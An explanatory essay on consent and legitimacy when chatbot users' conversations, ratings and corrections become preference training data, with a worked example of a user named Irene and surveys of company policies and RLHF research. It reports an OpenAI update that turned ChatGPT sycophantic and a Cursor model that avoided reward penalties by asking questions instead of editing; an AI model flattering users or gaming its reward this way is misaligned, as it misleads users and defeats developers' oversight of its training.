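# Consent and legitimacy when user conversations become preference training data

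## What is a user agreeing to when a chatbot learns from their conversations?

Companies that run consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train new models on users' conversations and on their reactions, such as the ratings they click and the corrections they type. *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that all six train on chats by default and that some give users no way to refuse. Users agree to this, if they agree at all, by accepting the terms of service or leaving a default setting unchanged. Privacy lawyers, research ethicists and political theorists have different reasons to doubt that this is enough. One reason is that the training affects everyone who uses the resulting model, including people whose words never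 went into it.

Irene, an invented user, is 58 and started taking blood-pressure tablets on Monday. By Thursday she feels dizzy whenever she stands up. She tells a chatbot about the dizziness and the tablets and asks whether she should worry. The chatbot first attributes the dizziness to dehydration. When Irene replies that this ignores the tablets, it names them as a likely cause and advises her to ring her doctor or a pharmacist before skipping a dose. Irene wanted to hear that she could skip tonight's dose, so she presses thumbs-down and closes the app.

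Her thumbs-down is explicit feedback, meaning a deliberate rating, and her correction is implicit feedback, meaning evidence of satisfaction or annoyance that a company can gather from ordinary use. Either can become preference data, which records which responses people like better or worse. Companies use this data to train a model's behaviour. The thumbs-down doesn't include a reason, and in this case she gave it to the better of the two answers.

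### Where the conversation goes

Suppose Irene uses Gemini with the "Keep Activity" setting on. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the company saves her chat to her account, along with details such as her general location, and deletes it after 18 months unless she picks another period. Human reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors, check a subset of chats. They judge whether replies were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before a contractor sees it. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if Irene deletes the conversation from her history.

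A user who thinks she is rating one answer about dizziness may be handing over much of what she told the chatbot that day. If Irene had switched Keep Activity off, Google would not have trained its models on the conversation, but pressing the thumb button allows it to. Her feedback includes the last 24 hours of her chats and any files she put in them. OpenAI can also use an entire conversation for training once the user rates a response, even if she has opted out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years.

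The companies remove some personal details before training. OpenAI takes "steps to reduce the amount of personal information" in its training datasets. In *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Anthropic promises to cut the link between a chat and the user's ID, and to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data". Neither company promises to remove everything, and a conversation can identify someone without an email address attached. Irene might have named her clinic, her doctor and the day of her appointment. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the filters would catch such details. In an interview reported in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026), Jennifer King, who led the Stanford comparison, complained of "very little transparency" about what companies remove.

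Outsiders can learn little about the training itself. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained each model on. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI ticked "no" for data from users' interactions with that model and "yes" for data from its other products, explaining that it may use people's interactions with ChatGPT. A conversation with one model can therefore help to train a later one, which the person who wrote it may never use. No outsider could tell from a document like this whether Irene's conversation did so. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, evaluated 38 earlier summaries by various developers and mostly gave them a C for transparency and lower marks for usefulness.

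### Three kinds of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer repeatedly adjusts the model to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text from the ones before it. The model learns grammar, facts and habits of writing this way. OpenAI puts the text for GPT-6 Astra at more than 10 trillion tokens, and Irene's chat would be a few hundred of them. Anthropic stresses that models learn general patterns and do not store text like a database. But it also trains Claude not to repeat personal data that the training may have captured incidentally, which suggests that models can retain some of it.

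In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour it wants, typically a request paired with a good answer. A reviewer might rewrite the reply to Irene to explain why stopping suddenly can be risky and what a pharmacist could tell her tonight. Her question and the rewritten answer would then be one example.

Preference training uses comparisons or ratings of responses and doesn't require an ideal answer to imitate. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first builds a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a response, and then adjusts the chatbot until its responses score well. In this kind of training, a user's thumbs-down can count against a response. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists instruction tuning data, reinforcement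 learning data and human-preference data among the materials for Gemini 3 Pro.

The company could use Irene's conversation in any of these processes, and it would take something different from her in each. It might use the conversation as text for a model to imitate, including her phrasing and medical details. It might keep only her question as a practice problem, which a new model answers many times while a grader other than Irene scores the attempts. In that case, her opinion of the original reply plays no part. Or it might want her opinion, and use her reaction as a verdict on a response.

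A person could sensibly agree to one of these and refuse another. Irene might be happy for her question to be used but appalled that a moment's irritation should count as medical guidance. Somebody with a more embarrassing complaint might feel the opposite. The companies do not describe the use in enough detail for either of them to make that choice. Google says that it trains models on Gemini chats but does not specify the stage of training, and OpenAI writes of "further training on the conversations people have with it". Irene is, roughly, being asked to help improve the product.

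### What makes consent valid

Consent changes what other people are allowed to do. Hurd (1996) writes in *The Moral Magic of Consent* that "when we give consent, we create rights for others". For example, reading someone's diary wrongs them unless they have given permission. Similarly, if Irene has a claim to keep her conversation private, a contractor who reads it without permission wrongs her, but her consent would make the reading permissible.

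The consent has to be valid, however. *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) lists the five things that writers on medical ethics usually look for: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself. In Irene's case, the company must tell her what it will do with her conversation, and she must understand what it tells her. She must choose without being controlled by other people, and be capable of making such a decision. She must also authorise the use by some act that she means as permission.

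People who run consent procedures tend to treat disclosure as if it were all that consent requires. Beauchamp and Faden cite a 1982 survey in which only 26 percent of American physicians connected informed consent with a patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment. Most seemed to think it meant explaining things to the patient. A company makes the same mistake if it publishes an accurate privacy notice and assumes that this is enough for consent.

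Beauchamp and Faden also separate two meanings of the term. In the first, a person intentionally authorises something, with substantial understanding and without being controlled by others. In the second, she gives an approval that satisfies an institution's rules. A thoughtful minor can consent in the first sense but not the second, because the law does not recognise a minor's consent. The reverse is possible with click-through consent, in which a user presses "accept" or simply keeps using a service. Irene may have satisfied every rule in the contract without authorising anything in the first sense.

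These rules mostly follow notice-and-choice, a regulatory approach in which a company discloses its practices and the user decides whether to accept them. Under an opt-in system, the company uses the data only if the user says yes, while under opt-out it uses the data unless the user says no. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* records that Anthropic moved Claude from opt-in to opt-out in September 2025.

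Opt-out relies heavily on silence, which does sometimes amount to consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a patient who does not protest when a nurse approaches with a syringe. Even writers who are suspicious of "presumed" consent accept this example, because a convention gives the patient's silence its meaning. They object to inferring consent where no such convention exists. An untouched switch in a menu that Irene never opened looks much more like the cases they object to, although a company could try to establish a convention by making the switch hard to miss.

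A fair objection is that a chatbot should not be held to a hospital's standard of consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in most commercial transactions, the law does not require a seller to disclose everything relevant and check that the buyer has understood. Part of the answer is that the standard varies even within medicine. According to the same entry, the case for robust consent is stronger when an intervention has greater risk and impact, when it is more value-laden, and when the practitioner has greater conflicts of interest and less supervision. Training on Irene's chat carries nothing like the physical risk of surgery, but the company profits from the use and she cannot monitor it, so applying the looser commercial standard also needs justification.

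A stronger version of the objection is that the company may not need the user's consent at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses research on anonymised health records, where the main danger is a data breach. Few patients can assess that danger, so asking each of them for consent may not protect anyone, and legal and technical safeguards may do more good. If some training on chats is similar, a company could be entitled to do it without valid consent from anyone.

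### Permission to use data and authority to shape values

A further question is legitimacy, meaning the standing to make a decision that affects others, regardless of how good the decision is. For example, a school must follow its head teacher's mediocre timetable even if a parent pins a much better one to the noticeboard.

An employee of the company could call Irene, explain what a reward model is and what her rating might do, check that she has understood, and give her a week to think. If she then says yes, the company may use her data under any of the standards above.

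Suppose a user, Irene, marks down a reply because it told her to ring a pharmacist before skipping a dose. If enough users share her impatience, and the company trains the next model towards what they prefer, that model will give the advice less often or less firmly. One of the people who gets the softer answer is Tomas, whose tablets are dangerous to stop suddenly. Nobody asked him, and Irene could not have agreed on his behalf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyses consent as one person's agreement to what another does to her, under a certain description. Irene's consent therefore covers what the company does with her conversation, but not what a later model tells Tomas.

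Irene also didn't decide how the model should talk about medicines. The company decided that users' ratings would count, how much they would count against a pharmacist's opinion or its own written policy, and which complaints it would ignore. Her permission gave the company material to use in making those decisions. If the company also needs authority to make them, that authority has to come from something other than her permission.

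Whether a company has permission to use its training data is a separate question from whether it has the right to choose the model's values. A company could leave users' chats alone and pay every rater under a scrupulous contract, and people could still ask who gave it the right to decide how a model speaks to Tomas. Or a fairly chosen public body might write the rules for medical advice, and the company might then train the model to follow them with conversations it had no permission to use. The values would come from a legitimate source, but Irene would still have a grievance.

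None of this means that Tomas must sign a form. Changes to traffic regulations have large effects on accident rates, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, nobody thinks they require each citizen's consent. Traffic officials act under a public mandate, however, which an AI company lacks. The company's defenders can reply that it doesn't need one, since a newspaper chooses its editorial line without polling anyone and readers who dislike it can buy another paper. That comparison is weaker if competing chatbots are all made in much the same way. About half of American adults have used an AI tool, according to a Pew Research Center estimate reported by ABC News, and all six developers in the Stanford HAI comparison train on their users' chats by default. Tomas can easily switch chatbots, but he may well end up with another one that people like Irene have helped to train.

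## How does a user's reaction change a model's behaviour?

When Irene presses thumbs-down, the company stores her reaction, but the chatbot she is talking to doesn't change. Her reaction can affect a model only after the company has turned it into a number that training can push up or down. Developers use reactions because they often can't write down what they want. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* introduces the idea with the example of a backflip. Nobody has a formula for a good one, but most people can watch two attempts and pick the better one. Good advice about dizziness is similarly hard to define.

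### From comparisons to scores

Suppose a company shows people two replies to Irene's question. Reply A names her tablets as a likely cause and reply B blames dehydration. The reward model has to give each reply a score, written r_A and r_B, so that the gap between the scores predicts which reply people will choose. Developers usually connect the two with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

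P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. If A scores one point more than B, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the formula gives 1/1.37, or about 0.73. A gap of three points gives 0.95. Only the gap matters, so scores of 4 and 3 give the same probability as scores of 104 and 103.

The reward model's first scores are poor, and people's choices correct them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule that Meta uses for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. If the model scores reply A one point above reply B, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce these penalties, which raises the chosen reply's score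 relative to the other reply's. A surprising choice causes a bigger adjustment than an expected one. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score replies that nobody has rated.

RLHF then trains the chatbot on those scores. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, each update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight it gives each signal shapes the chatbot's behaviour.

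Irene's opinion therefore affects the chatbot indirectly. If she prefers reply A, her choice changes the reward model, which then scores many practice replies on other subjects. Her judgement about dizziness could affect what the chatbot says about headaches.

The reward model only predicts what people would choose, and its predictions are least reliable for replies unlike any that people have rated. Developers often penalise the chatbot for drifting too far from a reference version of itself, but they can still train it too far towards replies that the reward model scores highly. Meta's reward model scored one new character model's replies above its predecessor's in 70.7 percent of comparisons on users' conversations. When Meta released the new model, a measure of how much active users engaged with the characters fell by 2.9 percent. Nie and colleagues now try to keep that rate of higher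 scores below 65 percent.

### A thumb with nothing to compare it with

Irene gave a thumbs-down to a single reply, so there is no pair to put into the Bradley–Terry formula. One solution is to train a model that reads a conversation and a reply and estimates the probability that the user will press thumbs-down. The developer can then use that probability to set the reward.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward from the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to replies. Users give a heart to about one reply in a thousand. The training data contained a million examples, 100,000 with hearts and 900,000 labelled as not having received one. The researchers combined this reward with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, then tested three versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

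The version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them than the baseline, or roughly 1,280 per million replies instead of 1,000. Its tone became more cheerful, and its helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. It also said goodbye too often, with the share of replies containing "bye" rising from 0.72 to 2.8 percent. In some conversations, the chatbot said goodbye in every message. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant exchange, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to have one. Training therefore rewarded the model for saying goodbye, although users presumably meant the heart as something like "thanks".

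A lighter weight on hearts produced 9.7 percent more of them and reduced helpfulness by 4 percent, a balance Han and colleagues considered healthier. No user chose between the two versions. The researchers also found that their heart predictor was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request.

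A developer can also train the chatbot without the predictor, using a method called KTO, which takes single responses labelled good or bad and trains the chatbot towards the good ones and away from the bad ones. OpenAI has not said in detail how it processes single ratings, but in April 2025 it released an update that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. It withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic.

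### Learning from the next message

Users rarely rate replies, but they often comment on them while trying to get what they want. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to classify the messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations whose users received free access in exchange for sharing them. In about 27 percent of messages, users tried the same request again with some feedback, and after the fifth turn that share was 83 percent. Users expressed praise in only 1.25 percent of messages.

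Irene's remark that the first answer ignored her tablets belongs with those second attempts. A method called self-distillation can train on it without anyone labelling it as a complaint. A chatbot usually does better once it has read an objection, as Irene's did. Self-distillation aims to make the chatbot behave from the start as it would have after reading the objection.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, begin with the original reply and compute the probability that the model gave to each of its tokens. They then add the user's follow-up to the prompt, with an instruction to use this future message as a guide, and compute the probabilities of the same tokens again. The model doesn't write a new answer at this stage. It only reassesses the old one. The training signal for each token is the log-ratio:

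log [ P(token, given the conversation and the follow-up) / P(token, given the conversation alone) ]

Suppose the first reply began "You are probably dehydrated", and the model originally gave "dehydrated" a probability of 0.6. Given Irene's objection, that probability falls to 0.1. The log-ratio is log(0.1/0.6), about −1.79, so training makes the word less likely the next time someone describes similar symptoms. A token whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.5 would have a log-ratio of about +0.92, and training would make it more likely. The word "are" might stay at 0.9, which would make its log-ratio zero.

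This method gives much finer guidance than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down because it can assign a negative value to one word without penalising the rest of the sentence. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, and the negative values fall on the superfluous words. If the next message is unrelated, such as a multiplication problem after a request for an email, the values are close to zero and the model barely changes.

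For their main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used about 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had filtered for signs of dissatisfaction or requests for revision. These yielded about 50,000 interactions, each consisting of the conversation so far, a reply and the user's next message. The researchers trained four fairly small open models on these interactions and tested each model before and after. The scores below are percentages. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, IFEval measures how well the model follows explicit instructions, and the last column covers hard mathematics and coding problems.

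| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

The smallest model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but got worse at mathematics and coding. The two Olmo models' scores hardly changed. When the researchers replaced the filtered conversations with a random sample from WildChat, Qwen3-8B still improved on the first two tests, though by less, and its score on the hard problems fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

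A further check makes it fairly clear that the users' reactions caused the change in behaviour. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the chatbot's replies in the same conversations, without using the reactions, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Those replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which were older models. The complaints that WildChat users made to OpenAI's models had changed the behaviour of other developers' models.

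### Rewriting answers and profiling users

Meta researchers have used follow-up messages to create the pairs that Bradley–Terry training needs. In the version that Jin and colleagues call user-guided rewrites, a model uses the user's objection to revise the original reply. The revision enters the training data as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. In Irene's case, the system would record that she prefers an answer about her tablets to the one about dehydration, though she might never have seen the revised answer and nobody asked her to compare the two.

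The researchers also used a model to summarise each user's preferences from their past conversations, and called this summary a persona. For example, a persona might include a user's repeated requests for analogies, or a preference for step-by-step working in mathematics and brief answers about daily life. The researchers included the persona with the training pairs so that the model could learn to fit its answers to the user. For requests with no follow-up, they generated 64 candidate answers, scored them using a reward model that was given the persona, and trained on the best and the worst.

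The researchers applied both methods to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and compared its answers with ChatGPT's original answers to 100 WildChat users. An AI judge that considered each user's history preferred the untrained model's answers to ChatGPT's 32.5 percent of the time. This rose to 52.0 percent after training on rewrites, and to 54.9 percent when the model could also consult the user's persona. In a control, training on rewrites made without seeing the users' objections raised it to 46.3 percent. The objections therefore helped, but more than half of the improvement came from generating a fresh answer and training on it. Ten human participants preferred the trained models to the untrained one about 73 percent of the time.

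On AlpacaEval 2.0, the model trained with persona-based scores rose from 20.9 to 77.9 percent, but a control whose reward model ignored the personas reached 77.0, so the personas added little. They added more, 8.3 points, when the judge assessed how well an answer suited the particular user. The researchers also report that average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5 to 31.8 percent in an experiment where simulated users pointed out wrong steps in solutions to mathematics problems.

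Most of the gains depended on filtering. A reward model discarded rewrites that it scored below the original answer, and a further filter removed low-quality examples. Training on rewrites improved performance by 23.4 points on the tests based on real users and 17.7 on standard benchmarks with this filtering, but by only 2.5 and 3.3 without it. Much of what users typed was therefore of little use until a model trained on other people's preferences had helped filter it.

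### When reactions mislead

A user can be annoyed with a good answer, as Irene was. For *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 186,000 reactions from WildChat and noticed that users often objected when the chatbot had rightly refused a sensitive request. They had a language model look for such cases, and it corrected 572 labels, about 0.3 percent of the total.

The correction made the smaller of the two reward models favour refusals more often. On a test in which the right choice was to refuse a sensitive request, it chose correctly 90.4 percent of the time, compared with 28.5 percent for a version without the correction. But on harmless requests, it chose the helpful answer over the refusal only 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 97.0 percent without the correction. A few hundred user reactions had pushed the reward model strongly towards answering, and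 the correction, which used a model to decide which users' complaints were fair, moved it back towards refusing.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, are more sceptical of the approach. They found that the requests preceding users' praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because people praise a chatbot for agreeing to requests it should have refused. Feedback was also hard to detect. In conversations the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4o-mini found only 36 percent of the feedback, and 39 percent of the messages it flagged contained none.

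Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, in several ways. They first used KTO to encourage replies that users had praised and discourage those that had drawn complaints. The results were mixed, and Vicuna's score on WildBench, a set of demanding real requests, fell from 26.0 to between 21 and 24. They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the replies that had drawn complaints, using the complaints as a guide. Training Vicuna on these rewrites from WildChat raised its score on 80 short questions from 6.09 to 6.86, a better result than with rewrites that ignored the complaints. But it lowered Vicuna's WildBench score to 23.4, compared with about 28 after training on the rewrites that ignored the complaints. The researchers suggest that a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may become worse at following a request that already spells everything out.

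These results don't refute the later ones, because the research groups trained different models and mostly used different tests. Self-distillation also has no separate step for detecting complaints, so it avoids one source of error that Liu and colleagues measured. The benefit of user feedback seems to depend on the training method, the filtering and the kind of task, so more feedback won't necessarily produce a better model.

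Mistakes can also build up if a model learns from its users every day. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, gave very small language models simulated shopping tasks each day and trained them each night on the attempts that the simulated customer appeared to have liked. A separate model classified the customer's reactions. In one experiment, three of five such models collapsed after the first night. Each had been trained on one to three failed attempts that ended with the customer politely giving up, with words such as "thank you so much for trying". The separate model had classified these reactions as full approval.

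Kongsilp then built a stricter reader, which first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. With it, four of five models performed nearly as well for two weeks as models trained on the true outcomes. By day 60 their performance had dropped sharply, even though few of their lessons were wrong, and Kongsilp could not establish why.

In a customer-service simulation, customers couldn't check whether the agent had really changed their booking. They thanked it sincerely and the reader understood them correctly, but 80 percent of the conversations it accepted as training examples were failures. After training, the larger of the two models completed 4 percent of its test tasks, down from 23 percent. Models trained only on true successes also declined, to 13 percent, so the misplaced thanks can't explain the entire fall.

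A commercial chatbot is far larger than these models, and its developer mixes many sources of data and tests each version before release, so one or two polite customers are unlikely to ruin it. But a larger model would still have the problem that the customer-service result points to, because a reaction can't contain information that the user didn't have. Irene knows whether an answer was clear and addressed her question, but not whether it was medically right.

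### Training on live use

Several companies have published accounts of training models on their own customers' conversations, and Meta's is the most detailed. Nie and colleagues report 15 successive versions of Meta's character models. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta trained the models on conversations from the live apps. It first filters the conversations for safety and for details that could identify someone. Paid annotators then read some of them and rank or rewrite the replies. The annotators' rankings supply the main reward, as Meta found users' own signals too noisy for this purpose.

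Meta helps select training examples for its AI characters with two models, one that predicts whether a user will give a thumbs-up and one that predicts whether the user will send another message within ten minutes. The stated goal is engagement, which Meta measures by how many people use the characters and how much they use them. In week-long comparisons, seven of the eight versions released after the launch improved on both measures, by up to 8.8 percent for the number of users and 19.4 percent for the amount of use.

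Cursor, which makes a programming tool, updates its model much faster. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe collecting billions of tokens from programmers' sessions, converting the programmers' responses into rewards and releasing an updated model as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the model's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the programmer's code, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor also trains the model that suggests the next piece of code on whether people accept its suggestions. A new version of that model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

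The Cursor team found that the model could avoid a penalty on a risky task by asking the programmer a question instead of making an edit, because part of its reward depended on its edits. It did this more and more until the team noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Programmers who answered had no reason to suspect that the questions came from a flaw in the scoring.

Users' reactions can also affect which model people get without becoming training data. Before a release, OpenAI tries a candidate model on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their choices between answers and their patterns of use. The results help OpenAI decide whether to release the model to everyone else.

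### Casting a vote by talking

Irene pressed thumbs-down to judge a reply, even if she had no idea where her judgement would go. She typed her correction to find out about her tablets, and would have typed the same words if nobody ever trained a model on them. A company using any of these methods for follow-up messages could still treat the correction as evidence of how future models should answer. She didn't mean it as permission for anything, so if the company has her consent, that consent must have come from outside the conversation.

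She also can't tell whether her message counts for or against the reply, because the developer decides that and she never sees the decision. Jin and colleagues would count her message against the reply about dehydration, but Meta's ten-minute measure would count it in the reply's favour because she carried on talking. Peng and colleagues treat some related follow-up questions as a mild sign of approval. Not reacting can also count against a reply, since Han and colleagues used replies without a heart as their negative examples.

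A company could reply that all businesses learn like this, and that a baker doesn't need customers' consent to bake fewer rye loaves when they don't sell. That seems right for a count of how many programmers keep an edit, but less convincing for Irene, because self-distillation uses her actual words and the medical conversation around them. Kleine Buening and colleagues themselves write that using such data requires "appropriate transparency, consent, and governance mechanisms".

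One person usually has a tiny influence on a model, but 572 labels were enough to change how a reward model treated refusals, because they all concerned the same behaviour. Few users may ever have discussed dizziness and blood-pressure tablets, so a handful of impatient people could have a disproportionate influence on how a model handles that subject.

A company could confine the effect to the person who caused it. In a simulation by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a model trained on a single user's follow-ups suited that user better than the original model did more than 95 percent of the time after 200 interactions. If Irene had her own copy of the chatbot, her impatience would affect only her. In a shared model, it also affects the advice Tomas gets, and he has no way of knowing that another user's impatience on a bad evening influenced it.

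## What do companies tell users, and what choices do they offer?

If Irene wanted to know where her thumbs-down might go, she would have to work it out from privacy policies, help pages and the wording of a settings menu. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) did this for Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, the study behind the Stanford comparison. They note that, by some estimates, the six companies have nearly 90 percent of the American chatbot market.

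### Twenty-eight documents

The researchers started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to any other policy that covered the company's consumer chatbot. They also opened a new account with each chatbot and collected the documents linked during sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings. They labelled the contents of all 28 documents by hand, and a colleague checked each person's labels. Most labels came from the principles of California's consumer privacy law, but the researchers added others for practices that privacy laws don't describe, such as training a language model.

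The table gives their main results. A dash means that they found no clear statement either way.

| Practice | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on chats by default | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offers a clear way to opt out | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps chats indefinitely | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Allows accounts for ages 13 to 18 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
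| Trains on uploaded documents | – | – | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| Trains on uploaded images | – | – | No | Yes | – | – |
| Trains on chats that people have annotated | – | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Trains on users' feedback | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Trains on data from its other products | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The row on feedback matters most for preference data, and only Anthropic and Google have a "yes" there. OpenAI has a dash, although it had used ratings as a reward signal in its sycophantic update of April 2025. King and colleagues found no clear statement in OpenAI's documents from May 2025 that the company trained on ratings.

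Amazon's written policies don't mention AI training, but King and colleagues count it among the six companies that train on chats by default. They rely on a notice in the chat window, where Amazon tells users that it may keep their interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Google and Meta also say only that they could use chats for training. King and colleagues treat companies that use such wording as training on chats unless they rule it out. That is a sensible rule for someone deciding what to type, but the wording shows only that the companies have reserved the right to train on chats.

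The study's text and tables are also inconsistent in places. In the text, the researchers write that Google offers no clear way to opt out and may train on uploaded images, and that Amazon accepts users from age 13. On opting out, the table is closer to Google's current pages, which describe a setting that stops most training.

### Facts spread across many pages

California requires privacy policies to be comprehensive, but King and colleagues found that nearly every company described practices in subsidiary documents that its main policy left out. To establish what OpenAI did with chats, they had to read its privacy policy, a data processing addendum and four pages of frequently asked questions. They call this kind of disclosure "disorganized at best and misleading at worst". Most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not about changes to the subsidiary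 documents. However, some subsidiary documents were easier to read than the main policy, and companies had linked to them from the chat window, where users are more likely to look.

In a version of *How your data is used to improve model performance* dated 13 March 2026, OpenAI told users that it would not train on their new conversations once they opted out. It didn't mention that rating a reply creates an exception. The help-centre page with the same title now mentions this exception.

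The companies differed most over children. Google trained on the chats of users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in, and Microsoft didn't train on the chats of signed-in users under 18. Anthropic accepted only adults but did not check users' ages before they opened an account. The researchers found no separate rule for teenagers at Amazon, Meta or OpenAI, and inferred that these companies probably trained on teenagers' chats as they did on adults'. Their finding that four of the six companies appear to train on children's data therefore rests on Google's opt-in policy and on the lack of a separate rule at the other three. OpenAI now lets a parent control the training setting on a linked teenager's account.

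Only Microsoft listed the details it removes from chats before training, including names, phone numbers and addresses. It also blurs faces in images. Amazon, Google and Meta made no commitment to strip personal details from training data. King and colleagues cite a Business Insider investigation in which contractors who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely saw information that identified users. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats.

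Companies were also vague about how long they keep conversations. Meta said it keeps information for as long as it needs it to provide its products, meet its legal obligations or protect its interests. All six companies appeared to keep at least some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks, even where the table has a "no".

The study covers six American companies at one point in time and leaves out some documents, such as the technical reports that accompany new models. It also examines what companies write, which may differ from what they do. A company might remove more personal details than it says it does, or never use a permission it has reserved. Several companies revised their policies during the research, and Anthropic reversed its position on training before publication.

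### How Anthropic changed its default

Anthropic's consumer terms once limited training on private conversations. In February 2024, they allowed it only if the user gave feedback or Anthropic's systems flagged the material for a safety review. By May 2025, they also allowed it if the user had explicitly opted in.

On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would start training its models on consumers' chats and coding sessions unless they declined. Existing users saw a pop-up, which The Verge's *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* (2025) describes. It had the heading "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies" in large letters and a big black "Accept" button at the bottom. In smaller print below the button, Anthropic asked users to allow the use of their chats and coding sessions "to train and improve Anthropic AI models". The switch beside this request was already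 on. Existing users could postpone the decision by clicking "Not now", while new users made it when signing up.

The Verge gave the deadline as 28 September. Anthropic later moved it to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026). After that date, users had to choose a setting before they could keep using Claude.

The choice also affects how long Anthropic keeps conversations. According to *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company keeps them for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if the user refuses. A user who allows training can still keep a particular conversation out of future training by deleting it. The change applied only to new or resumed chats. But Anthropic's training data can include an entire conversation, so a user who reopened an old chat to add one question may have contributed all the earlier messages too.

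Anthropic said the data would help it detect harmful content more accurately, with fewer false alarms about harmless conversations, and would help future models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning. *Anthropic users face a new choice* (Loizos, 2025) reports that when a reporter asked what had prompted the change, the company referred her to its blog post. King and colleagues suggest a commercial motive across the industry, since developers have already collected most of the English text on the web and their own customers have become an attractive source of more. The two explanations are compatible, because a company can want better safety filters and also want to keep up with its competitors.

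Critics objected mainly to the pop-up. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* called it a "dark pattern", an interface that manipulates people into a choice, and argued that the design encourages users to accept quickly and without thinking. The Verge warned that many users might press "Accept" without reading what they were agreeing to.

Anthropic did at least ask every existing user, and it also sent an email about the changes. OpenAI, according to The Decoder, quietly had training on by default from the start. The button Anthropic's users had to press, however, accepted the new terms and also gave permission to train unless they noticed the switch and turned it off. A user who pressed "Accept" to get back to work sent the company the same signal as one who had read the request and agreed. Yes and no buttons of equal size would have distinguished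 the two.

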